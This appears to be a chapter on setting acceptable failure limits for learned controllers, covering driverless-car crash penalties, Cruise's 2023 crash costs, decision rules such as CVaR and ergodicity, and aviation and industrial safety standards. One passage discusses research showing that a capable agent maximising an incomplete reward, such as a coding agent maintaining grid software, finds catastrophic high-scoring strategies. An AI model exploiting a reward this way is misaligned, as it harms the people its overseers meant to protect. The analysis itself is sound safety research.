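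Under even the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk driver's crash rate from police-reported crashes for that age group, multiplied by 37 to allow for alcohol. The comparison is rough because police never hear about many small collisions that a simulator would count, but it would take an enormous number of unreported crashes to close the gap.

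Their estimate for the drunk teenager is roughly 2,000 km per crash. Setting even that standard would require raising the intersection function's collision penalty from 10 points to about 180,000.

Researchers have a practical reason to avoid heavy crash penalties. An untrained controller crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty may teach it to stay still, which is the right choice at its current skill level but keeps it from getting the practice it needs. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the controller learned to drive acceptably.

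Knox and colleagues reply that the harm done by a crash is the same however well the controller drives, while the penalty that gets an untrained controller moving depends on its current skill. They suggest starting with a controller that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers would write down the true reward separately from the training reward and report scores on both. This answers the objection in principle, but the paper leaves it to later work to show that training this way succeeds.

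The reward functions came from research published between 2017 and 2020, so they are weak evidence of how today's taxi companies price a crash. They show that a reward can be good enough for training but useless for deciding whether to deploy. For the true reward, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, using the value of a statistical life for deaths, and summing the gains and losses for everyone affected. Designers would then have a reason for each weight beyond the fact that training worked.

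### Why a controller may not learn from a correct penalty

A controller trained by trial and error learns from a penalty only when it incurs one. Suppose it would crash on average once in 100 million episodes and trains for 10 million. It has about a 90% chance of never crashing in training, in which case a penalty of 10 points and one of 10 billion produce the same controller. If it does crash, one enormous penalty among millions of ordinary rewards can destabilise training. Engineers often cap extreme rewards to prevent this, but the controller then receives the same penalty for minor damage as for a death.

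Controllers can also forget which states are dangerous. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning kept returning to catastrophic states, even on toy problems. As a controller improves, it stops visiting these states, so its recent experience contains fewer examples of them. Further training then erases what the network had learned about the danger, so the controller returns to those states, fails, learns to avoid them and eventually forgets again.

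Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second model that estimates the probability that a catastrophe is imminent. They used it with Q-learning, a method in which the controller estimates the return it can expect from each action in each state. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts that estimate towards the reward just received, r, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from this target:

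r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here γ is the discount on future rewards, F(s′) is the estimated probability of imminent catastrophe and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 50 and F is 0.3, the target falls by 15 points even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The penalty therefore applies every time the controller approaches the danger, not only when it fails.

Lipton and colleagues report that the method solved toy environments where ordinary training had failed and improved scores on several Atari games. The extra penalty changes the objective, so it can make a controller too cautious, but they prove a limit on how much it can reduce average return. The method still needs examples of catastrophe to train the fear model. For a car, those have to come from a simulator or from near misses, and the fear model won't penalize a kind of failure that appears in neither.

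Later work has kept the idea of a separate warning signal. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also treats fear as a reward that the controller generates internally, and draws on how animals recall earlier encounters to judge a present danger. König and colleagues retrained their CartPole controllers on past failures without a fear signal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a danger that better training would increase. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. If the reward leaves out enough of what people care about, a sufficiently capable agent will find an outcome that scores well and is catastrophic. Under their conditions an incompetent agent is safe. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there. They prove that avoiding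 catastrophe by specifying the reward more fully would take an impractically large amount of information, and that limiting the agent's capabilities can work instead.

Even for a car, the right penalty for crashes doesn't address harms that the designers left out of the reward. Such omissions matter more for a software agent with access to a power grid than for a controller that can only steer and brake.

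### What one crash cost Cruise

A company's C can far exceed the direct claim, as shown by the losses of Cruise, a driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

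Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA the next day. Employees had tried to show the regulator a video that morning, but technical problems stopped the relevant part from playing. They supplied the video later that day without correcting the report, and another report ten days after the crash didn't correct it either.

California had allowed Cruise that August to run taxis around the clock throughout San Francisco, Fortune (2024) reports. After the crash, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's driverless licence. Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to a later Fortune article (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *A woman was dragged by a self-driving Cruise taxi in San Francisco* (2024) puts the reported settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million. The fines and accounting charges appear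 in General Motors' *Form 10-K* for 2024.

| Cost | Amount | Link to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Reported settlement with the pedestrian | $8–12 million | Direct |
| Three government fines | $2.1 million | Resolved inquiries that followed the crash |
| Charges in 2023 for the pause in operations | $529 million | Close |
| Charges in June 2024 for delaying the Origin, a purpose-built taxi | $631 million | Uncertain |
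| Charges in December 2024 for ending the taxi programme | $522 million | Uncertain |

The 2023 charges alone were 44 to 66 times the reported settlement. Excluding $250 million of non-cash restructuring charges leaves $279 million, which is still more than 20 times what the pedestrian reportedly received. A company that earned $0.50 a mile and expected to lose $529 million from every such crash would need to have fewer than one per billion miles to avoid losing money.

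Adding the 2024 charges would bring the total to almost $1.7 billion, but one crash should not be blamed for all of that. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the end of the taxi programme to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. Cruise had already lost $1.9 billion in 2022, before interest, tax and certain one-off charges. General Motors also expected the restructuring to cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year, so closing the programme avoided future losses as well as giving up possible profits.

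Cruise's misleading reports make the cost of the dragging even harder to estimate. NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty was for incomplete crash reports, and the $500,000 criminal fine was for a false one. If Cruise had described the dragging at once, it might have lost less public trust and returned to the road sooner. A company can't estimate its C from the accident alone, because its conduct afterwards also affects the cost.

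Cruise is also an extreme case. Waymo has had several recalls without losing its whole service, so a developer who assumed a Cruise-sized loss after every serious failure would probably overestimate the average loss. Society also lost less than the company in at least one respect, because Cruise's passengers could still take other taxis, whose owners gained the fares.

### When others share the loss

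The opposite problem arises when a company pays for only part of the harm it causes. Suppose a failure costs society $50 million but the company only $10 million, and the company collects the full benefit of $0.50 a mile. The company breaks even at five failures per 100 million miles, while society breaks even at one. At three failures per 100 million miles, the company gains $0.20 a mile and society as a whole loses $1.00. The company has calculated correctly for its own C, so better testing wouldn't change its decision.

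Competition can make this worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner takes nearly the whole prize, but a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that deployment is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

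Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

If V = 100, π = 0.9, D = 1,500 and I = 10, the leader expects 90 − 150 − 10 = −70 and the follower expects −150. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow because the leader's payoff is 80 higher. Doubling D lowers the payoffs to −220 and −300 but leaves the difference at 80, because both rivals bear the same loss. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't make either rival more willing to wait.

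Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a rival will race for any prize worth more than about 11, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds about 178. It has a positive expected value for the two rivals together only if the prize exceeds about 344, because both bear the cost of a catastrophe. A larger D raises the second and third thresholds but not the first, so rivals deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

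The result depends on the baseline, because a company that holds back gets −150 only if its rival deploys anyway. If the rival also waits, the company gets 0. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race starts, but once the race is under way, each side expects the other to continue. The disagreement is therefore about whether rivals can credibly promise to wait, which the algebra can't settle.

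Rivals who each think they are the safer developer have a further reason to hurry. If one side believes its own chance of safe deployment is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.8, it expects to gain another 0.1 × 1,500 = 150 points by deploying first. The same reasoning justifies replacing a human driver with a safer taxi, and it is sound if the belief is true. But both rivals can believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

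Driverless taxis fit the model poorly because Cruise bore a large loss of its own and several taxi companies can share a market. The model does apply to public trust, because one company's crash can make passengers and regulators wary of all of them. A company that expects a careless rival to damage the whole industry's reputation anyway has less to gain from being careful.

Tan's main remedy is to make the leader liable for a loss that the follower doesn't share. The leader would deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. In the two-player model, the liability has to reach 2D (3,000 in the example) for the leader to make the choice that is best for both, because the leader's own share of the catastrophe has cancelled out of its decision. The winner could instead share the prize, but the loser would have to receive about 48% of it for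 the same effect.

Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some premature deployments. Full liability is more realistic for a taxi company, because its failures are survivable and an insurer can often estimate the losses. If the company in the earlier example had to pay all $50 million for each failure, its limit would fall from five failures per 100 million miles to one, which is also society's limit.

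## Deciding whether expected value is the right rule

Even if a company bears the full cost of a failure, someone still has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of that cost. The break-even formula multiplies the cost by its probability, so a 1 in 100 million chance of losing $50 million counts the same as a certain loss of $0.50. There are two main arguments for weighting costs this way, and they apply to different cases.

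### Two arguments for expected value

One argument for maximizing expected value relies on averaging. If a company runs enough independent trips, its average result per trip will almost certainly be close to the expected value, so choosing the highest expected value also gives the best actual result. But when failures are rare, even a large number of trips may include too few failures for this to hold, because the standard deviation of the number of independent failures is about the square root of the number expected.

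At a rate of one death per 100 million miles, a fleet of 4,000 cars would cause an average of two deaths a year, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The number in any one year could easily be zero or four. All American driving at the same rate would cause about 33,000 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of about 180, or 0.5% of the average. The average is therefore a reliable guide to how many fatal crashes a national regulator will see in a year, but not to how many one taxi company will have.

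The other argument doesn't need repetition. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from four conditions on how a person ranks gambles:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
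- Independence: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y, if the other 90% brings the same outcome either way.

They proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). The xᵢ are the possible outcomes, the pᵢ are their probabilities, and u is a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is for that person. The result applies to a one-off decision, such as whether to let a learned controller land a spacecraft. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, stress that it doesn't involve averaging over people or time, and that nobody ever has to receive the expected amount.

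The theorem doesn't require utility to be proportional to money. The break-even formula does assume this, so it treats losing $50 million as 50 million times as bad as losing $1. The small firm that refused a favourable bet because one early failure would bankrupt it violates none of the four conditions, because its utility function can fall steeply near bankruptcy. Many objections to expected value are actually objections to the assumption of proportionality.

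Continuity is the condition that matters most for catastrophes. Someone who refuses any chance of a death, however tiny, in return for an everyday benefit violates it, and so does a rule that accepts only controllers with a formal proof of safety. Hardly anyone lives this way, since people accept a small risk of death when they drive to the cinema. Independence is more controversial. The economist Maurice Allais found that many people make choices that violate it, and Doctor and colleagues agree that expected utility often fails to describe behaviour, but this doesn't show that a developer should make choices the same way.

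### When a failure ends the operation

Averaging assumes that the operation carries on after a failure. Suppose instead that the first failure ends it. A controller then completes (1 − p)/p successful episodes on average before it fails. Each success earns b and the one failure costs C, so the lifetime value is

V = b(1 − p)/p − C = ((1 − p)b − pC)/p

The numerator is the expected value of a single episode. Dividing by p multiplies it by the average number of episodes the controller lasts, counting the one in which it fails. V is positive exactly when the expected value of one episode is positive, so the break-even limit stays the same. An operator who is only deciding whether to switch on one controller can use either value.

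Whether expected value is the right rule matters when the operator has to choose between two controllers. In this table, C is 100 for both, and the operation stops at the first failure or at the end of the planned run, whichever comes first.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a success (b) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure probability per episode (p) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Mean value of one episode | 0.90 | 0.49 |
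| Expected total, 1,000 episodes planned | 568 | 466 |
| Expected total, 10,000 episodes planned | 899 | 3,097 |
| Expected total, no planned end | 899 | about 4,900 |

A earns nearly twice as much per episode as B but lasts a tenth as long. A is the better choice for a planned run of up to about 1,570 episodes, and B is better for anything longer. A developer who ranked the two by average return would choose A regardless of the length of the run.

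This mistake arises because the mean for one episode of A counts a failure as a loss of only 100, although the operator also loses the rest of the operation, which would be worth about 4,900 with B in charge. The full loss from a failure is therefore about 5,000. With that figure, an episode of A is worth 0.999 − 0.001 × 5,000, or about −4. An episode of B is worth about zero, because its reward is offset by the risk to its own future. When C includes the lost future, the value of one episode ranks the controllers in the same order as lifetime value.

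*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to argue against expected value as a training objective. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes through the crowd will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

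But those averages are for one trip. Over N planned trips, the direct route's expected total is about 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^N), and the safe route's is 80N. The safe route's total is higher when N is 23 or more, so ordinary expected value gives the right answer when designers apply it to the whole job. If the owner can immediately replace a wrecked robot for less than about 900 points, or about nine points per trip on average, the direct route is better again.

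Another approach is to forbid irreversible moves instead of penalizing them. García and Fernández describe a method that allows only policies under which the system can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. They note that this isn't generally possible in many risky tasks; for example, a crashed helicopter can't recover on its own. Designers must still choose the probability, and the method doesn't include a way to weigh it against the benefit.

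### When one fault strikes every copy

Running thousands of copies of a learned controller doesn't average out risk as well as having thousands of human drivers does. One driver misreading a sign doesn't make the others misread it, but copies of a controller share the same learned parameters, so they will usually all fail in the same situations. An update can also give every car a new fault overnight. How many cars fail at once depends on how many meet the situation that triggers the fault. An odd arrangement of cones may affect one car at a time, but a storm or a city-wide power cut can affect hundreds together.

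Let p be the chance that a given car fails in a year and ρ the correlation between any two cars' failures. The variance of the number of failures per car in a fleet of N cars is

p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

The 1/N term shrinks as the fleet grows, which is the averaging a company hopes for. The term multiplied by ρ doesn't shrink, so adding cars can't bring the variance below about p(1 − p)ρ. The table shows a fleet of 4,000 cars, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal failure in a year, where each death costs $50 million.

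| Cars that each fault strikes | Chance of at least one fault in a year | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | Loss from one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 2 | 1.4 | $50 million |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 14 | $5 billion |
| 4,000 | 0.05% | 2 | 89 | $200 billion |

The expected loss is $100 million a year in all three rows, so the break-even formula gives the same answer for each. If failures are independent, expanding to 20,000 cars reduces the standard deviation from 71% of the expected number of deaths to 32%. If every fault affects every car, the standard deviation stays at about 45 times the expected number, however many cars the company adds.

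This should change the decision only if 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 separate deaths. They may be, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and a recall can take every copy off the road. In that case, the calculation should count the whole event as more than 100 times C. Someone who thinks grouping the deaths makes no difference has no reason to object to the break-even formula here.

Limited liability gives a firm that cares only about its expected profit a reason to be less cautious, although the prospect of bankruptcy makes some firms more cautious. A company with $1 billion in assets can't pay more than $1 billion. Its expected loss is about $100 million a year if failures are independent, $20 million if each fault strikes 100 cars, and only $500,000 if each fault strikes all 4,000. Its expected profit is therefore highest with the kind of fault that would do the most harm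 at once.

### Rules that give more weight to rare losses

Developers who don't want to use the expected value of money or points have several alternatives. The mildest is a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so a large loss hurts more than its size in dollars suggests. Take a firm with reserves W whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. It should deploy if

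(1 − p) ln(W + b) + p ln(W − C) > ln W

When b is small compared with W, this is very nearly

p < b / (W ln(W/(W − C)))

With b = 1 and C = 1,000,000, a firm with 100 million in reserve can accept about one failure per million episodes, practically the same limit as under expected value. The limit falls to one in 1.4 million for a firm with 2 million in reserve, and to one in 2.6 million for a firm with 1.1 million. A firm with 1 million or less should refuse to deploy, however small the failure probability. The utility function therefore accounts for a small firm's risk of ruin while barely changing the limit for a large firm.

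Exponential utility depends on the size of the loss but not on the firm's wealth. García and Fernández give the objective and an approximation:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E(R) + (β/2)Var(R)

R is the return, and a negative β makes the rule cautious. The approximation is popular because it needs only a mean and a variance, but variance can underestimate rare, severe losses. If β is −10/C, the exact formula lowers the acceptable failure probability to about 1/2,200 of the break-even limit. The approximation lowers it only to a sixth of that limit, so it allows a failure probability about 370 times too high.

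A worst-case rule chooses the policy whose worst possible return is highest. Any controller that can fail has a worst return of −C, so the rule never deploys one if switching it off earns zero. The rule can't help choose between a driverless car and a human driver, because both can kill someone. García and Fernández report that the extreme pessimism of a worst-case version of Q-learning could do more harm than good when Gaskett tested it on a simulated cliff. A version that gave equal weight to the best and worst next steps was about as pessimistic, though it sometimes reached the goal.

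A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. It requires

P(catastrophic failure) ≤ ε

and allows any controller that meets this limit. If ε is larger than p, the controller passes whether a failure costs a million dollars or a trillion, because C doesn't appear in the rule. If ε is smaller than p, the controller fails the test however much good it would do. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold as a main weakness of such constraints.

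Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does take the size of the loss into account. It is the mean of the worst fraction a of outcomes, so with a = 0.01 it is the average over the worst 1%. Suppose p is smaller than a. The worst fraction then contains all the failures, which have total probability p and return −C, and enough successes to fill the remaining a − p:

CVaR = [(a − p)b − pC]/a

Requiring this to be at least zero gives

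(a − p)b ≥ pC

p ≤ a × b/(b + C)

The limit on the failure probability p is the break-even probability p* multiplied by a. A developer who looks at the worst 1% of outcomes must therefore achieve a failure probability 100 times lower than p*. If p is a or more, the worst fraction contains only failures, CVaR is −C, and the controller doesn't pass. Setting a = 1 includes every outcome, so CVaR equals expected value.

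This table compares the highest acceptable failure probability under each rule when a success earns 1.

| Rule | C = 1,000,000 | C = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Logarithmic utility, 1.1 million in reserve | 1 in 2.6 million | None |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.000005 | 1 in 29 million | About 1 in 10²⁷ |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
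| Chance constraint, ε = 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst case | None | None |

With the larger loss, a controller that barely meets the chance constraint loses an average of 1,000 per episode to earn 1. It therefore makes more sense to add a chance constraint to an expected-value test than to replace the test with one.

A less obvious problem with CVaR is that the limit depends on what counts as one outcome. Applying the 1% rule to single miles reduces the taxi's break-even limit from one death per 100 million miles to one per 10 billion. For a company with 4,000 cars that applies the rule to its worst 1% of years instead, the limit is about one per 1.4 billion miles if failures are independent. If each fault kills 100 people at once, the limit returns to one per 10 billion. The yearly version is better for a fleet because its limit becomes stricter when cars share faults.

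CVaR also violates the independence condition. Suppose a controller with b = 1 and C = 1,000,000 fails once in 200 million episodes, so it passes the 1% rule. Now suppose there is a 99% chance that a regulator will cancel the project, so that it earns nothing, and the developers must commit to a decision beforehand. The worst 1% of outcomes now consists of failures and cancelled projects, with no successes to offset them, and its mean is −0.005. Under the rule, the developers should reject the controller in advance, even though they should accept it if the project survived.

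### Averages over time

Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory makes a more radical objection, which is that expected value averages over possible worlds that nobody can live in. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, illustrate it with a repeated coin toss. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. The expected gain is 5% a round:

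(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% per round. A player who keeps going will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Expected wealth still grows because a tiny share of players become extremely rich.

Whether a player's wealth grows over time depends on how much they bet. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round gains 12.5% on heads and loses 10% on tails, so their wealth grows by about 0.6% a round in the long run. Baumann and colleagues report that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm didn't find a winning strategy in this game. They describe three remedies, such as training on a transformed return, that produced better strategies, but researchers have tried them only on fairly simple tasks.

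Peters calls a quantity ergodic when its average over time for one player equals its average across many players at one moment. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014), the two averages agree when gains and losses add up from round to round, and differ when each round multiplies what the player already has. Expected value is appropriate when the averages agree, and also for a large group whose members pool their results.

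Most of the controllers discussed here earn and lose fixed amounts that add together. A company whose taxis earn $0.50 a mile doesn't stake a share of its wealth on each trip, so Peters's own argument supports using expected value as long as the company survives. Gains and losses multiply when a company reinvests its profits in a larger fleet, or when each failure loses it a share of its customers.

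Time averages give little help when a failure ends the operation. Controllers A and B both fail eventually and earn nothing afterwards, so over infinite time each averages zero per episode, even though B is worth more than five times as much as A. In the delivery example, the safe route has the higher time average only because Baumann and colleagues assign it no risk.

Economists' general reply is that Peters has chosen a particular utility function. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) states that maximising growth over time is the same as maximising expected utility, with a logarithmic utility function when gains multiply and a linear one when they add. Peters and Adamou accept this equivalence and extend it to other kinds of growth. They see it as an advantage because the way wealth changes then determines the utility function, whereas in ordinary theory it depends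 on personal taste.

The equivalence has at least one exception. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) considers gambles that pay a known amount at an uncertain date, and finds that no utility function of wealth gives the same answer as the time average.

The main dispute is whether everyone facing the same gamble should be equally cautious. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the growth rule with expected utility for an investor choosing between shares and a safe asset. If shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, an investor following the growth rule would borrow to put 125% of their wealth into shares. Under expected utility, that figure is divided by the investor's risk aversion, so someone with a risk aversion of 5 would invest 25%. The two rules give the same result only when risk aversion is 1. Toda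 admits that this comparison won't persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility, so he criticizes ergodicity economics mainly for making too few testable predictions.

Doctor and colleagues have a better counterexample, because it doesn't assume their own theory. A person with $10,000 has to choose between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, so they are certain to end up with less than a cent. The second has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying their wealth by 10 and otherwise wipes out practically all of it, so they have a more than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million. Almost everyone would choose the second process, but the first has the higher average growth rate, because growth is measured with a logarithm, which makes near-total loss count as almost infinitely bad. Peters and Gell-Mann concede that their method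 offers little insight into one-off gambles, though they think few real decisions are of that kind.

### Losses with no upper limit

If failures vary in size, C in the break-even formula is the mean loss. That mean can be finite even if the possible loss has no upper limit, in which case p* is still above zero. But losses larger than any on record may determine the mean.

Suppose every failure costs at least $10 million and the chance that it costs more than x is $10 million divided by x. The mean cost is infinite without a cap, but about $56 million if society can lose at most $1 billion in one failure. Raising that cap to $1 trillion raises the mean only to $125 million. If the chance falls more slowly, as the square root of $10 million/x, the same change in the cap raises the mean from $190 million to about $6.3 billion, which lowers the acceptable failure probability by a factor of 33.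 A few dozen ordinary crashes don't provide enough data to tell which of these two distributions is right.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a stronger result, known as the dismal theorem. It concerns how much people should give up today for one extra, certain unit of consumption in the distant future. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and η the strength of people's risk aversion. Leaving aside impatience, the answer is

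E[exp(−ηY)]

If the outcome Y follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected value of exp(−ηY) is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. But we have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, and allowing for that uncertainty gives Y a distribution with fatter tails than the normal. The probability of a very negative Y then falls only as a power of |Y|, while exp(−ηY) grows exponentially, so the expected value is infinite however many observations we have.

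Taken literally, Weitzman's model implies that people should sacrifice almost everything now to have slightly more after a catastrophe. He avoids this by putting a finite value on civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life. The amount people should sacrifice is then finite, but it depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to set.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. Utility has to fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and very low consumption has to be likely enough. In a simplified version, utility near zero behaves like −c^(1−α), where c is consumption and α is risk aversion, and the probability density of c behaves like c^k. Expected utility is finite only if

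k + 2 − α > 0

It is finite for α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite for α = 3.5 and k = 1, so a fat tail is not enough on its own to make it infinite. Nordhaus also found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption didn't appear to have a fat enough tail.

The objection to infinite disutility is harder to answer. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the theorem's utility function, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, although nobody thinks a real society should. Nordhaus adds that knowing the expected loss is infinite isn't enough to choose a policy. The worst outcomes make no difference to the choice between policies if no available policy can prevent them. Similarly, expected value can't rank a learned controller against its human alternative if both carry some chance of an infinite loss.

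None of this is a serious obstacle for a taxi, because one crash can kill only a limited number of people. It matters more for systems whose failures can spread, such as software that runs a power grid. Nordhaus's criticism is a convincing argument against infinite losses, but Weitzman is still right that the answer can depend on a cap that nobody has good evidence for.

### The defenders' full reply

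Defenders of expected value can answer most of these objections by arguing that the rule already rejects the bad bets when the loss is counted in full. If a failure ends the operation, C should include the lost future. If a shared fault does extra harm by affecting many cars at once, C should include that harm. If one failure would bankrupt the firm, the firm should use a utility function that reflects how bad bankruptcy would be for it.

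Requiring a non-negative CVaR for the worst 1% is almost the same as multiplying C by 100 and then using expected value. If a death is valued at $14.2 million, the current US figure, a regulator who applied this stricter rule to each mile separately would give up $1.42 billion of benefit to prevent one death. That money would prevent 100 deaths if spent on other safety measures at $14.2 million per death prevented. Anyone who prefers the stricter rule needs a reason for valuing the one life above the hundred. Doubt about p can be a reason, but then the rule is compensating for poor evidence, and the regulator should relax it as the evidence improves.

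This reply is strong, but the formula gives developers no guidance if they can keep raising C until it produces the answer they wanted. They need to fix C and the utility function before they see the test results, and explain both well enough for an outsider to object.

For very capable systems, setting the right penalties for harm may be impossible, because a safe reward needs the impractically large amount of information that Marklund and colleagues describe. Learning the reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand doesn't avoid this problem. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. The grid's operators would have to set a penalty for every harmful strategy that a system better at planning than they are might discover.

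## Failure limits set by regulators and developers

Regulators rarely ask a developer to state C or a utility function. They limit how often something may fail, or set a standard such as "no worse than a careful driver", without specifying how bad a failure is. This avoids an argument about how to value a death, but it also makes the limits hard to compare, because each one measures something different.

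### One in a billion flight hours

The limit for airliners appears to be the strictest. American law requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, puts this at an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Less severe failures have looser limits.

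| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

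Each step down the table divides the allowed probability by 100. This would fit the break-even formula if each class of failure did 100 times as much harm as the one above it, so that every class offset the same share of the benefit. But the catastrophic limit was not derived from that formula.

British regulators worked it out when they certified Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Adding up the probability of every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

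10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would exceed the original target for all of them combined by a factor of three. The guidance also allows a calculated figure of up to three times 10⁻⁹ to count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. The FAA says that the numbers are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

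With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. A design also does not comply if experience shows that the catastrophic condition can occur, even when its calculated probability is 10⁻⁹. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has nearly the same rule. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* also limits hidden faults. If a catastrophe needs two failures and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the combined probability of such hidden failures may not exceed 1 in 1,000.

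Designers usually meet the limit with backup channels. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of failures affect both channels at once, the combined rate rises to one in 10 million, 100 times the limit. Two copies of the same neural network would probably share far more than 1% of their mistakes, so a second copy would add little protection against those mistakes. The FAA guidance calls for a separate analysis of such common causes, including errors in the specification and the design.

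### Reliability of a safety function

Factories and process plants use IEC 61508, an international standard that grades safety functions rather than accidents. A safety function might close a valve when the pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels, with one scale for functions that work continuously or often and another for functions needed no more than once a year.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous or frequent use | Chance of failing when needed, rare use |
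|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Level 4 looks close to the aviation figure, but it counts a different kind of failure. A dangerous failure here means that the function doesn't work, which hurts people only if a hazard also arises. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, stress that the standard separates integrity, the chance that a function does what its specification requires, from the amount of risk the function removes.

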